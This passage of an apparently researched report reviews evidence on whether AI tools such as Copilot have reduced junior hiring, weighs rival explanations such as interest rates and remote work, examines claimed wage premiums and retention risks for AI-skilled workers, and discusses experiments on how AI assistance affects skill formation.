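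A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. That average includes the roughly four in five reviewed firms whose decision the review did not change. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop must have come from the remaining fifth, where it was about five times as large. The researchers work in logarithms, so the calculation is −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or a fall of about 34%. The same calculation with quarterly data gives the study's main result, a 29% fall in technical hiring among firms "induced to adopt".

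The firms "induced to adopt" are that fifth, which bought Copilot because the review made it easy and would not have bought it yet otherwise. The estimate does not cover eager firms that would have bought it at once, or firms that had a review and still declined. An eager firm with a long list of software to build might react quite differently, perhaps by hiring more.

For an average firm, a 29% fall means about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The 7.6% average is more certain because its margin of error excludes zero. Firms also had 14% fewer technical vacancies open, and these took no longer to fill, so the firms appear to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them.

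Nearly all of the reduction fell on junior software engineers, whose hiring dropped by roughly 40% among induced firms. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change, and junior hiring did not fall in technical jobs with little coding, such as systems engineering. This pattern fits the German managers' greater willingness to use AI for standardised junior tasks than for complex ones. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires at these firms went into coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that buying Copilot reduced this to 52%. The experienced engineers whom firms hired after a review also had about 1.3 more years of experience than those hired before it.

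Raymond and Dillon tested the obvious alternative explanations. Reviews before 2023 did not reduce hiring, so the drop is unlikely to come from annual budget cuts that coincide with reviews. Firms did not hire fewer accountants after a review, so a general freeze on office hiring is also unlikely. Interest rates and remote work affected firms with early and late reviews alike, so they can't easily explain a difference that appears after the review date. This makes the study the strongest evidence so far that an AI tool has reduced junior hiring.

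This evidence is about programmers, though, and may not apply to other jobs. Coding was one of the first kinds of work that AI did well, and a firm can test a program more easily than it can test a letter to an angry customer. The 29% also can't be applied to the whole economy. A graduate whom a large firm turns away may find work at a smaller one or in another technical job, so total employment could fall by less than the firms' own figures suggest. It could also fall by more, if firms with Copilot take business from competitors that then have to shrink.

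The study covers the period up to June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. The agents that firms use in late 2026 can complete whole programming tasks. They could cut junior hiring further, or make software so cheap that firms want much more of it.

### Evidence from résumés, government records and job advertisements

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked beyond programmers in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Only 10,433 firms qualified, but they employed about 16% of the workers. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its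 earlier trend.

These firms chose to adopt AI, so the study is open to the problem that Raymond and Dillon avoided. However, junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022, which supports the comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter, to rule out anything that affected all of the firm's staff alike. They again found a drop of roughly 9%.

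Government records show a similar pattern by industry. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares state-industry combinations by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring of young workers dropped immediately. Tucker also found signs that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, as in the payroll data.

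Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that, in the year after ChatGPT's release, US advertisements for software developers with up to three years' experience fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for more experienced developers. Junior vacancies in mechanical engineering, where generative AI can do much less, showed no such fall. The drop for junior developers was mainly at larger firms and in larger labour markets.

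Westby and colleagues also found employers asking for more experience in jobs with the same titles as before, so new graduates no longer qualify for these jobs, even if they are still called "junior". The junior vacancies that remained put more weight on problem-solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on technical AI skills. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* similarly finds that job advertisements across the economy have come to include less work that AI can do. Changes to the tasks within jobs account for about 39% of that shift and changes in which jobs employers advertise account for 52%, and junior jobs changed in both ways.

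Young workers without a degree may be worse affected than graduates, who are the focus of much of the public discussion. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 9% among those without a degree and about 3% among graduates. The estimate for graduates was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. This fits the payroll data, where the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is wider in occupations that employ few graduates.

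### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the effect the payroll study attributes to AI was caused by higher interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI systems, but their objections still deserve an answer.

One objection is that much of the decline in junior jobs seems to have come too early for firms to have replaced those workers with AI. Almost half of the decline that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old. OpenAI did not offer a version with data protection for companies until that August. Even in late 2023, fewer than one in ten large US businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

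Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300, while the groups above it stay the same size. Exposed occupations had the steepest slowdown in hiring, so they would show the largest fall in young workers even if employers had treated all ages alike.

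Their third argument is based on 238 million US job postings. In the most exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles have fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, and junior postings levelled off sooner. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

The Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine* gives partial answers. It reports that the rate at which workers age out of the youngest group barely changed. It also finds a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, where the arithmetic effect of the freeze should be smaller because people start younger. Interest rates have stabilised and then fallen, yet the gap has kept widening. Allowing for interest rates hardly changes the paper's estimate, as the table above shows.

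That last answer is weaker than it looks because the two sides measure sensitivity to interest rates differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to the sectors where people work. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional services, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. The Stanford team used scores for individual occupations, which rate construction jobs as highly sensitive and many office jobs as less sensitive. Those scores are based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss the effect on office jobs in 2022. Tucker instead estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy and concluded that these changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

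The critics seem largely right about the timing of the early decline. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs* notes that when the Stanford team added further controls in February 2026, the fall in young workers' employment was not notable until 2024, when both the models and firms' use of them had advanced a lot. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may possibly have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, but they could not test this. If it is correct, some of the lost hiring was based on expectations of the technology, and firms that cut back too early may start hiring again.

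The studies probably disagree about postings because they used different definitions. Westby and colleagues found junior vacancies falling behind senior ones, while Iscenko and Curto Millet did not, although both used data from Lightcast. Westby and colleagues covered only software developers and sorted advertisements by the years of experience required. Iscenko and Curto Millet covered all highly exposed occupations and used Lightcast's own labels, which it infers from job titles and descriptions. If an employer keeps the title "junior developer" but starts requiring five years' experience, Westby and colleagues would no longer count the job as junior, but Lightcast might.

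### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest a different possible cause of the fall in junior hiring, which is remote work. New starters learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and they need someone to notice their mistakes. Working from home makes all of this harder, so a firm with remote staff has a reason to prefer people who already know the job. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can do. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations on both measures, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

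The researchers used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, AI exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. Remote work predicted a similar fall. When the researchers included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire a smaller share of juniors from 2023 to 2025.

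This contradicts the payroll study, where allowing for remote work reduces the gap only a little. The Stanford team used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and copied their method as closely as it could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The method is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two studies also use different data, with payroll records in one and online profiles and advertisements in the other. They define "junior" differently too, by age in the payroll study and by seniority in Lambert and Schindler's, so a 40-year-old career changer in a trainee post counts as junior only in the latter.

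Bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists mostly can't work from home but have fairly high AI exposure. Among jobs of this kind, employment of young workers has also grown more slowly where exposure is higher, which remote work doesn't easily explain. Remote work can't readily explain Raymond and Dillon's result either. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI. Their finding concerns the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, and they mainly criticize studies that rely on exposure scores without observing who uses AI.

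### Counts that show no fall at all

Some researchers see no decline in entry-level work. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million job postings that the data company LinkUp collected from US employers' own websites. Entry-level jobs made up 12.6% of postings in 2025, a higher share than in any of the previous eight years except during the hiring surge after the pandemic. Industries that advertised more AI jobs also tended to advertise more entry-level ones. LinkUp counted 532,475 entry-level postings in the last quarter of 2025, up 63% from 326,076 in the first quarter of 2018.

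These figures are a useful check on claims that entry-level work is vanishing, but they don't measure AI's effect on junior hiring. Most of the period from 2018 to 2025 came before generative AI was in wide use, so a rise over the whole period could hide a fall since 2022. A national total also combines care homes, shops and software firms. The payroll study also found young people's employment growing in less exposed occupations, so both results can be true. A fast-growing industry may well advertise for both AI specialists and trainees without one kind of hiring causing the other.

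LinkUp has also reported a change in the opposite direction. *Inside the AI Revolution* puts entry-level postings down 70%, with overall hiring steady since 2022. The two figures can't describe the same postings. The 70% may cover a narrower group of employers, because the article later discusses firms with high AI exposure, but neither figure is safe to quote without knowing what LinkUp counted as entry-level.

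Other analysts differ mainly over how much the decline in young workers' employment matters. In the Dallas Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers and that the effect on total unemployment was slight. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for graduates.

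Studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. Raymond and Dillon cite 18 earlier studies, from the payroll work to a 2026 paper by Fairlie and Wu, with findings that range from lower demand for exposed workers to no effect to faster growth. Studies that compare occupations tend to mix the effect of AI with other changes in office work after 2022, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that such shocks account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring. Studies that compare AI adopters with other firms tend to understate any harm to hiring, because growing firms buy AI sooner. This could explain much of the growth in a study cited by SIEPR, in which employment at firms that had adopted AI grew by 10% over two years.

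Nobody has yet run a test like Raymond and Dillon's for accountants, claims handlers or paralegals, so the size of the effect outside coding is unknown. A reasonable guess is that AI has reduced junior hiring in office jobs with a lot of standardised work, though by less than the 19% gap suggests, and that it has accounted for a growing share of the decline since 2024.

### Fewer hires, and few extra dismissals

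Researchers agree much more closely on how junior employment falls, and most of the evidence points to less hiring rather than more layoffs. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable rise in separations after firms reviewed their contracts, and their data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. In the payroll records, separation rates for young workers have fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found fewer junior separations at adopting firms, but hiring fell much more. Dominski and Lee found that fewer young people without jobs were entering exposed occupations, while those already there were no more likely to leave. The main exception is a study of unemployment claims in California, cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

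Surveys such as BSI's, which uses the phrase "reduced or cut", do not clearly separate dismissing trainees from hiring fewer of them. The difference matters greatly to current trainees, who keep their jobs if their employer only hires fewer new ones. It mostly affects the employer through how fast the team shrinks and how easily anyone notices.

A hypothetical firm has 100 junior staff. Each year a quarter of them leave or are promoted, and the firm normally hires 25 replacements. It buys an AI tool and cuts its hiring by 40%, to 15 a year. It has 90 juniors after one year, about 83 after two and about 77 after three. If nothing else changes, the number settles at 60, because a quarter of 60 is 15. The team eventually shrinks by the same 40% as the hiring, without any dismissals, but most of the decline comes after the first year.

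This is why Raymond and Dillon could find a large fall in hiring but no detectable change in technical headcount. Their average firm employs 823 technical staff and, on the 7.6% estimate, made about 16 fewer technical hires over a year. That is 2% of the technical workforce, too small a change to detect in their data. They calculate that the shortfall would have to last about two years to become statistically detectable. A business may therefore be correct in reporting no change in its workforce a year after adopting AI, even if its junior team is on course to become much smaller.

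The hiring rate can recover even while a firm hires fewer people than before. Tucker found that the rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, and attributes this to fewer people being in work. The firm in the example above used to hire 25 people a year for a team of 100 juniors. In the first year of the cut, it hires 15, so the rate falls to 15%. Once the team has shrunk to 60, 15 hires are again 25% of the total, although the firm is still hiring ten fewer people a year.

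People who already have jobs may also feel some of the effects. Raymond and Dillon point out that when many firms slow their hiring at once, employees have fewer outside offers and less bargaining power when they ask for a raise.

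## Whether workers with AI skills earn more and are more likely to leave

Most employees lose bargaining power when hiring slows, but Zywave treats AI-capable workers as an exception. It assumes that demand for AI skills is rising, that these skills earn a wage premium, and that employers who don't match the premium lose workers with those skills. The evidence for rising demand is good, but the evidence on pay is mixed, and the evidence on departures comes mostly from surveys that ask people about their plans.

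### Demand for AI skills

The best-known figures on demand and pay come from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, analysed more than one billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories, 449 million of them from the US. It counted a job as an AI job if the advertisement required at least one skill from Lightcast's list of AI skills. PwC calls these "AI specialist jobs", but the label is misleading because the skills include writing prompts.

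AI postings rose by 68.9% between 2024 and 2025, while all postings rose by 8.6%. Technology, media and telecoms had the highest share of AI postings in 2025, at 11.4%, compared with 5.4% in financial services and 0.9% in health. In the US, PwC found that AI postings grew by two thirds to more than a million, but this was only 2.8% of the total.

Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025), in *Pay and Beyond*, found a similar trend in a random sample of ten million US job postings, also from Lightcast. In their October 2026 update, the share of postings listing AI skills rose from 1–1.5% before ChatGPT's release to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, it reached about 7%.

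Demand for AI skills is growing quickly from a low base, and more than 96% of US job advertisements still don't mention them. Some employers may expect new staff to use AI without listing it as a requirement.

Executives describe a much more severe shortage. *AI's new dual workforce challenge*, by Gigant and Sergent, reports a survey of 1,010 C-suite executives in which 94% said they lacked skills critical to AI, and about a third put the gap at 40% or more. 92% also reported having up to 20% more staff than they needed, so most reported both the shortage and the surplus that Zywave warns about. Gigant and Sergent are partners at BearingPoint, the consulting firm that ran the survey. "Up to 20%" could mean as little as 1%, and the new demand they describe includes AI governance and designing workflows for AI agents, which is closer to specialist work than to an accountant's use of a chatbot.

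### The 62% premium in advertised pay

PwC puts the average wage premium for AI skills in 2025 at 61.9%. The previous edition, PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), put it at 56%, up from 25% the year before. (The 2026 edition gives the previous year's figure as 57%.)

PwC calculated the premium by dividing all the postings in a sector into those that asked for an AI skill and those that did not, then comparing the average advertised salaries of the two groups. It acknowledges that it did not allow for education, experience or location, and its method, as PwC describes it, does not match occupations either. This is a much cruder comparison than PwC suggests when it illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, and refers to "comparable roles" in its full report.

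Suppose a retailer advertises ten shop jobs at $35,000 and one data analyst job at $75,000, and only the analyst ad mentions AI. By PwC's method, AI skills at this retailer earn a premium of 114%, even if the analyst would earn the same without them. This may be why PwC's highest premium, 118%, is in consumer markets, a sector with many low-paid jobs. The premium is 53% in financial services and 16% in government.

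The premium also changes too fast to plausibly measure what a skill is worth. PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) reports a UK premium of 34.2%, up from 11% a year earlier. It describes this as wages for workers with AI skills tripling in a year, but only the premium tripled. The average AI job went from paying 1.11 times as much as other jobs to 1.34 times as much, a relative rise of about 21%. Even that would be an unusually large raise for the same kind of worker, so much of it probably comes from a change in the mix of jobs that mention AI.

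### Closer comparisons

Even a comparison within one occupation can mislead. Firms that advertise for AI skills may pay all their staff well, and they may also be looking for more senior people. Workers who learned to use AI early may already have been more capable or more motivated people who would have earned more anyway. If so, teaching an average employee to use AI does not make that person worth 62% more to a competitor.

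Castaneda and colleagues allowed for some of these differences by comparing postings in the same industry and state with the same education and experience requirements. They found a premium of almost 30% by the end of 2025, about half of PwC's figure. Even that may be too high, because their list of controls does not include occupation. The comparison could still be between a machine learning engineer and a personnel manager with the same degree and years of experience. Only about 36% of the postings stated a salary.

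The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms. It was roughly 15% to 20% at firms of every size before late 2022, and has since approached 30% at smaller firms. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that smaller firms may have begun competing for workers they did not previously look for. They also note that an AI job may differ more from the typical job at a small firm than at a large one, which would raise the measured premium even if no firm were paying more for AI skills.

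Other estimates they cite are lower. Bone and colleagues found a premium of roughly 23%, more than the premium for a master's degree. Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues found about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the UK, and 5.8% for digital skills among people in the same role. These studies cover different years and skills, so better controls can't account for the whole difference between 62% and 5.8%. But the premium seems to shrink when the jobs being compared are more alike.

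### Office staff who use AI

Zywave's warning concerns people such as the accountant who checks invoices with AI, so it matters whether the wage premium extends beyond engineers. PwC's US analysis separates "AI user" jobs, which require AI literacy or the ability to apply AI tools, from "AI developer" jobs, which require advanced skills. In 2025, user postings grew by about 427,000, or 68.1%, and developer postings by about 44,000, or 50.2%. These figures work out to about eight user postings in total for every developer posting, so demand is growing for non-specialists as well as specialists.

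PwC does not give separate pay premiums for users and developers, but there are too few developers to explain most of the average. There are eight user jobs for each developer job, so even if developers earned 150% more than people in non-AI jobs, users would still have to earn about 51% more to bring the average to 62%. A likelier explanation is that many of the "user" jobs, such as marketing manager or financial analyst, would pay more than the sector's average with or without AI.

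An experiment can avoid this problem by varying only the candidate's AI skills. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of fictitious CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in the UK and the US. Participants chose which candidate in each pair they would rather interview, making 22,195 choices in August and September 2025. Each participant judged candidates for one of three jobs: office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Some CVs did not mention AI, while others listed AI skills, either with no proof or with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

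The AI skills on the CVs suited the job. An office assistant's CV, for example, might mention scheduling with AI, automated reports and prompts for office tasks. Such skills are very close to what Zywave means by talent that knows how to use AI.

If AI skills made no difference, a candidate would have a 50% chance of being the one invited. For candidates not disadvantaged by age or education, AI skills raised this chance to 55–60% for office assistants and 60–72% for software engineers. Graphic designers gained almost nothing from simply listing AI skills and somewhat more from a certificate. Across the three jobs, the gain was about 8 to 15 percentage points.

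AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. Candidates aged about 60 who listed no AI skills had only a 30% to 38% chance of an invitation when competing with candidates aged about 32. An AI certificate brought older office assistants close to or slightly above an even chance. Office assistants without a degree gained up to 25 points from a university's AI certificate.

So the advantage extends to ordinary office staff, and it comes from the AI skill itself rather than from a better employer or a stronger career. But the participants had nothing at stake in their choices, and they offered interviews rather than salaries. The advantage may also fade, because recruiters gave candidates who merely claimed AI skills nearly as much credit as those with certificates. Anyone can add that claim to a CV, and if most applicants do, it will no longer set them apart.

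Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on earnings in 2024, and its data should also have included raises people got by changing employers. AI tools and employers' interest in them have grown since then, so a small premium for ordinary users may have appeared. On current evidence, the accountant's premium is probably closer to 10% than to 60%.

### Whether AI-capable workers leave

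A better chance of an interview makes it easier to leave, but it doesn't show that people do. Records of actual departures are the best test, and the most relevant ones give little support to Zywave's warning. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable rise in separations at the firms they studied, though there should have been one if learning to work with Copilot had led large numbers of programmers to leave for competitors. A few of the most skilled users might still have left while their colleagues stayed longer than usual, which the total could hide.

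The figures that suggest a retention problem come from surveys. The most relevant is from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), which surveyed 15,000 employees in 29 countries in August 2025, all from organisations with at least 1,000 staff. Employees who had received more than 81 hours of AI training in a year were "55% more likely to leave" than others. EY attributes this to high demand for AI talent and to outside opportunities coming up faster than promotions.

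"More likely to leave" refers to employees' plans, which EY's (2026) summary of the survey calls "future intent". It counts employees who say they are likely to quit within 12 months, who made up 29% of the sample. EY also reports that only 12% of employees, or about 1,800 people, had that much training. If they were 1.55 times as likely as everyone else to plan to quit, about 42% of them planned to, compared with 27% of the rest.

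That is a large gap, but training may not have caused it. Ambitious people may both sign up for courses and look for better jobs, and someone who already plans to leave has good reason to learn a marketable skill first. Employees with over 81 hours of training may also be concentrated in technology firms or in countries where people change jobs more often. Eighty-one hours is about two working weeks, far more than an accountant needs to start using an AI tool, so the result may apply mainly to people who are becoming specialists.

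EY (2025) separately reported that heavily trained employees in the UK were 59% more likely to leave. The UK sample was 800 people, so if 12% of them had that much training, the figure is based on fewer than 100 employees.

The staffing company Randstad USA (2025) reported that 47% of workers would leave their job if their employer offered no AI training, up 22 points from a year earlier. This seems to conflict with EY's figure, which suggests that training makes people leave. Both could be true, because workers may resent an employer who doesn't train them and still have better options once they are trained. The risk that trained workers will leave is one reason firms hesitate to pay for general skills, which are worth as much to other employers.

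Randstad's figure is the weaker of the two. Its announcement gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and the company earns money when people change jobs. The answers are also hypothetical, since people can tell a survey they would leave over a missing course without having to find another job first.

According to HR Dive, the technology staffing business Randstad Digital found that 24% of workers in North America had quit a job because it offered no development opportunities. These workers gave their own reasons, possibly years after quitting, and "development" covers much more than AI.

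Some evidence suggests that heavy AI users have reasons to stay. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) reports that daily users are significantly more likely than others to trust management and feel secure, but PwC still warns that companies could lose them. It also found that AI use rose by 10 points across the workforce while access to learning fell by 8, so employers may be asking more of their staff while teaching them less.

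The 2026 job market is another reason to doubt that workers who plan to quit will do so. In October, *AI makes work more enjoyable* (Tilo, 2026) reported that one in four workers planned to quit. Three weeks later, *Report finds workers are staying around at their jobs* (Moore, 2026) reported that workers were staying put, many of them because they felt stuck. EY had already found in 2025 that the share of employees planning to quit had fallen from a peak of 43% to 29%, its lowest in four years, and described employees as "hunkering down" in a cooling market.

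AI-capable workers may find it easier to change jobs than their colleagues do, since postings that ask for their skills are growing about eight times as fast as postings in general. Workers who want to leave but can't are also a later risk, because an employer may lose several of them at once when hiring recovers. For now, the evidence supports a concern that AI-capable workers want to leave, but there is little sign that they are leaving in unusual numbers.

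### When a raise pays for itself

An employer can decide whether to pay AI-capable workers more without settling this question, by comparing the cost of the raises with the cost of the departures they would prevent.

In a hypothetical example, an employee earns $80,000 and would cost $40,000 to replace, counting recruitment, training and work left undone. A 5% raise costs $4,000 a year. Reducing the employee's yearly chance of leaving from 25% to 15% saves an average of $4,000 a year (10% of $40,000), so the raise pays for itself if it cuts that chance by at least 10 percentage points. In general, the required cut is the yearly cost of the raise divided by the cost of replacement.

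The result depends heavily on the actual size of the market premium. The table shows what would justify matching some of the premiums estimated above.

| Raise | Yearly cost | Required cut in the yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4,000 | 10 points |
| 9% | $7,200 | 18 points |
| 30% | $24,000 | 60 points |
| 62% | $49,600 | 124 points, which is impossible |

An employer who took PwC's 62% at face value would conclude that keeping the employee isn't worth the money, because the raise would cost more than losing the employee every year. At 9%, a raise can make sense for an employee who is quite likely to leave. A 5% raise cannot pay for itself if the employee's chance of leaving is below 10% to begin with.

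EY's survey allows a rough estimate of whether a 5% raise for heavily trained staff would be worthwhile. The share of these staff who intended to quit was about 15 percentage points higher than among other employees. If everyone who planned to leave did so, a raise that removed the whole difference would easily pay for itself. If only half of them left, the difference in departures would be about 7.5 points, and the same raise would lose money. For the raise to break even, at least two thirds of those who planned to leave would have to do so, which seems unlikely in a job market where many workers feel stuck.

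An employer usually can't tell who is about to leave, so it may have to give the raise to everyone with the same skills. For a team of ten, that costs $40,000 a year, and the raises have to prevent one departure a year to break even. But a replacement with the same AI skills may cost more than the person who left. If the new employee asks for $88,000, the departure costs $48,000 in the first year instead of $40,000, and the required cut falls from 10 points to a little over 8.

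Competitors can also offer more than higher pay. Castaneda and colleagues found that AI postings were more likely than comparable ones to advertise remote work and parental leave. An employee who wants to work from home may leave despite being offered a 5% raise, or stay without one if the employer allows two days a week at home.

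## How junior work trains experienced staff and managers

An employer can use raises to keep skilled staff, but someone has to train them first. In its warning about future managers, Zywave assumes that entry-level work provides much of this training. If it doesn't, an employer could leave routine tasks to AI and prepare future managers another way, such as through a course.

### From copying figures to running a team

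A junior analyst at an insurer might prepare a monthly report on claims. In her first months, she copies figures from three systems into a spreadsheet, updates the charts and sends a draft to a senior analyst. One month, the total for water damage is twice the usual, and she reports a surge in claims. The senior analyst sends the draft back because he knows one regional office has entered two months of claims at once. The next time a figure looks odd, she calls the office before writing anything. A year later, she designs reports herself. After three years, she discusses them with the head of claims, and eventually she checks the work of two newer analysts.

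Much junior work is repetitive, and a junior employee who prepares reports learns almost nothing the thirtieth time she copies the figures or resizes a chart. She develops judgment by deciding whether an odd figure is a mistake or a real change, choosing what managers need to know, and defending that choice when they question it. But copying the figures can be how she notices an odd one. If AI does the copying and she still investigates what looks wrong, she may well learn faster than before. If AI also explains the odd figures and writes the summary, she may produce better reports without learning how to judge one.

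Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, draw on apprenticeship theory, which holds that newcomers learn by doing small, low-stakes parts of a group's real work and gradually move on to more important ones. A senior software engineer they interviewed said that a newcomer to her team might start by adding a missing full stop to a live product and taking that change through review and release. The correction has almost no value in itself, but making it teaches the newcomer how a change reaches customers. Later tasks are larger and come with less guidance, until the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it.

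Senior colleagues can also learn whom to trust from how juniors handle routine work. Another engineer told Yu and Moon that he did minor tasks carefully and without complaint, and that people then gave him harder ones. An employer that gives all such tasks to AI therefore loses an easy way to find out which juniors are ready for more.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

A junior analyst can look up spreadsheet formulas, the legal definition of a claim and the steps for closing the month. These are codified knowledge, which is found in texts and procedures. She also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as the sense that a total can't be right. Tacit knowledge also includes the reasons behind a program's design and an intuition for where to look when something breaks, according to *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026).

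Some unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that one office enters its claims late, could be written down for an AI system to use. The analyst's sense that a total is wrong is harder to write down, because it comes from having seen many totals.

AI seems to have taken over the codified part of workplace teaching first. In 12 of 13 accounts from junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), AI now answers questions about how to write something or which tool to use. The developers still ask senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the software's overall design. This shift could help juniors learn if seniors spend the time they save on harder questions, but it could also mean that juniors and seniors talk less. One junior engineer told Feng and colleagues about now messaging teammates less often, and another remembered a mentor suggesting ChatGPT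 for any further questions.

Technical judgment is different from the ability to manage people. A head of reporting has to divide up the work, tell people when theirs isn't good enough and settle arguments about deadlines. An excellent analyst may be bad at all of this. Most experiments on AI and learning test technical or academic skills, such as finding an error in a program. Poor results are therefore a reason to worry about future experts, but they don't show that future managers will be worse.

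### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment closest to learning a technical skill at work, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked, and the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

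The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap reported in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes in total.

Mistakes probably explain part of the difference. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while coding, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors forced people to work out how Trio handles its tasks, which the quiz then tested. The two groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. The analyst who falsely reported a surge learned in much the same way, by getting something wrong and having to find out why.

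Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
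| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. However, these groups were tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with and might have done well in any group.

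Most of the participants weren't juniors, since more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four had three years' experience or less. They were learning Trio for the first time, but they could draw on other knowledge that a trainee lacks. They also had no reason to remember Trio after the session, whereas an employee who will need a tool every week has an incentive to understand it. The experiment took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents, which need less input from the user than the chat assistant they tested.

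### Answers, hints and explanations

Experiments that randomly assign the type of help provide better evidence on how to use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than a group without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of the group without AI.

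Too little help can leave beginners stuck. Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues compared types of AI feedback on the work of 329 students. Students revised their work 12.1% of the time when the feedback only prompted them to reflect, and 27.5% of the time when it also gave specific directions. Beginners often didn't know how to act on a general prompt. The junior analyst might have the same problem if an AI tool only prompted her to "consider the quality of the data", while a suggestion to compare the regional offices would give her somewhere to start.

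Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that even brief help can affect what people do next. In one experiment, 585 adults worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. They had all done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so motivation may explain part of that difference.

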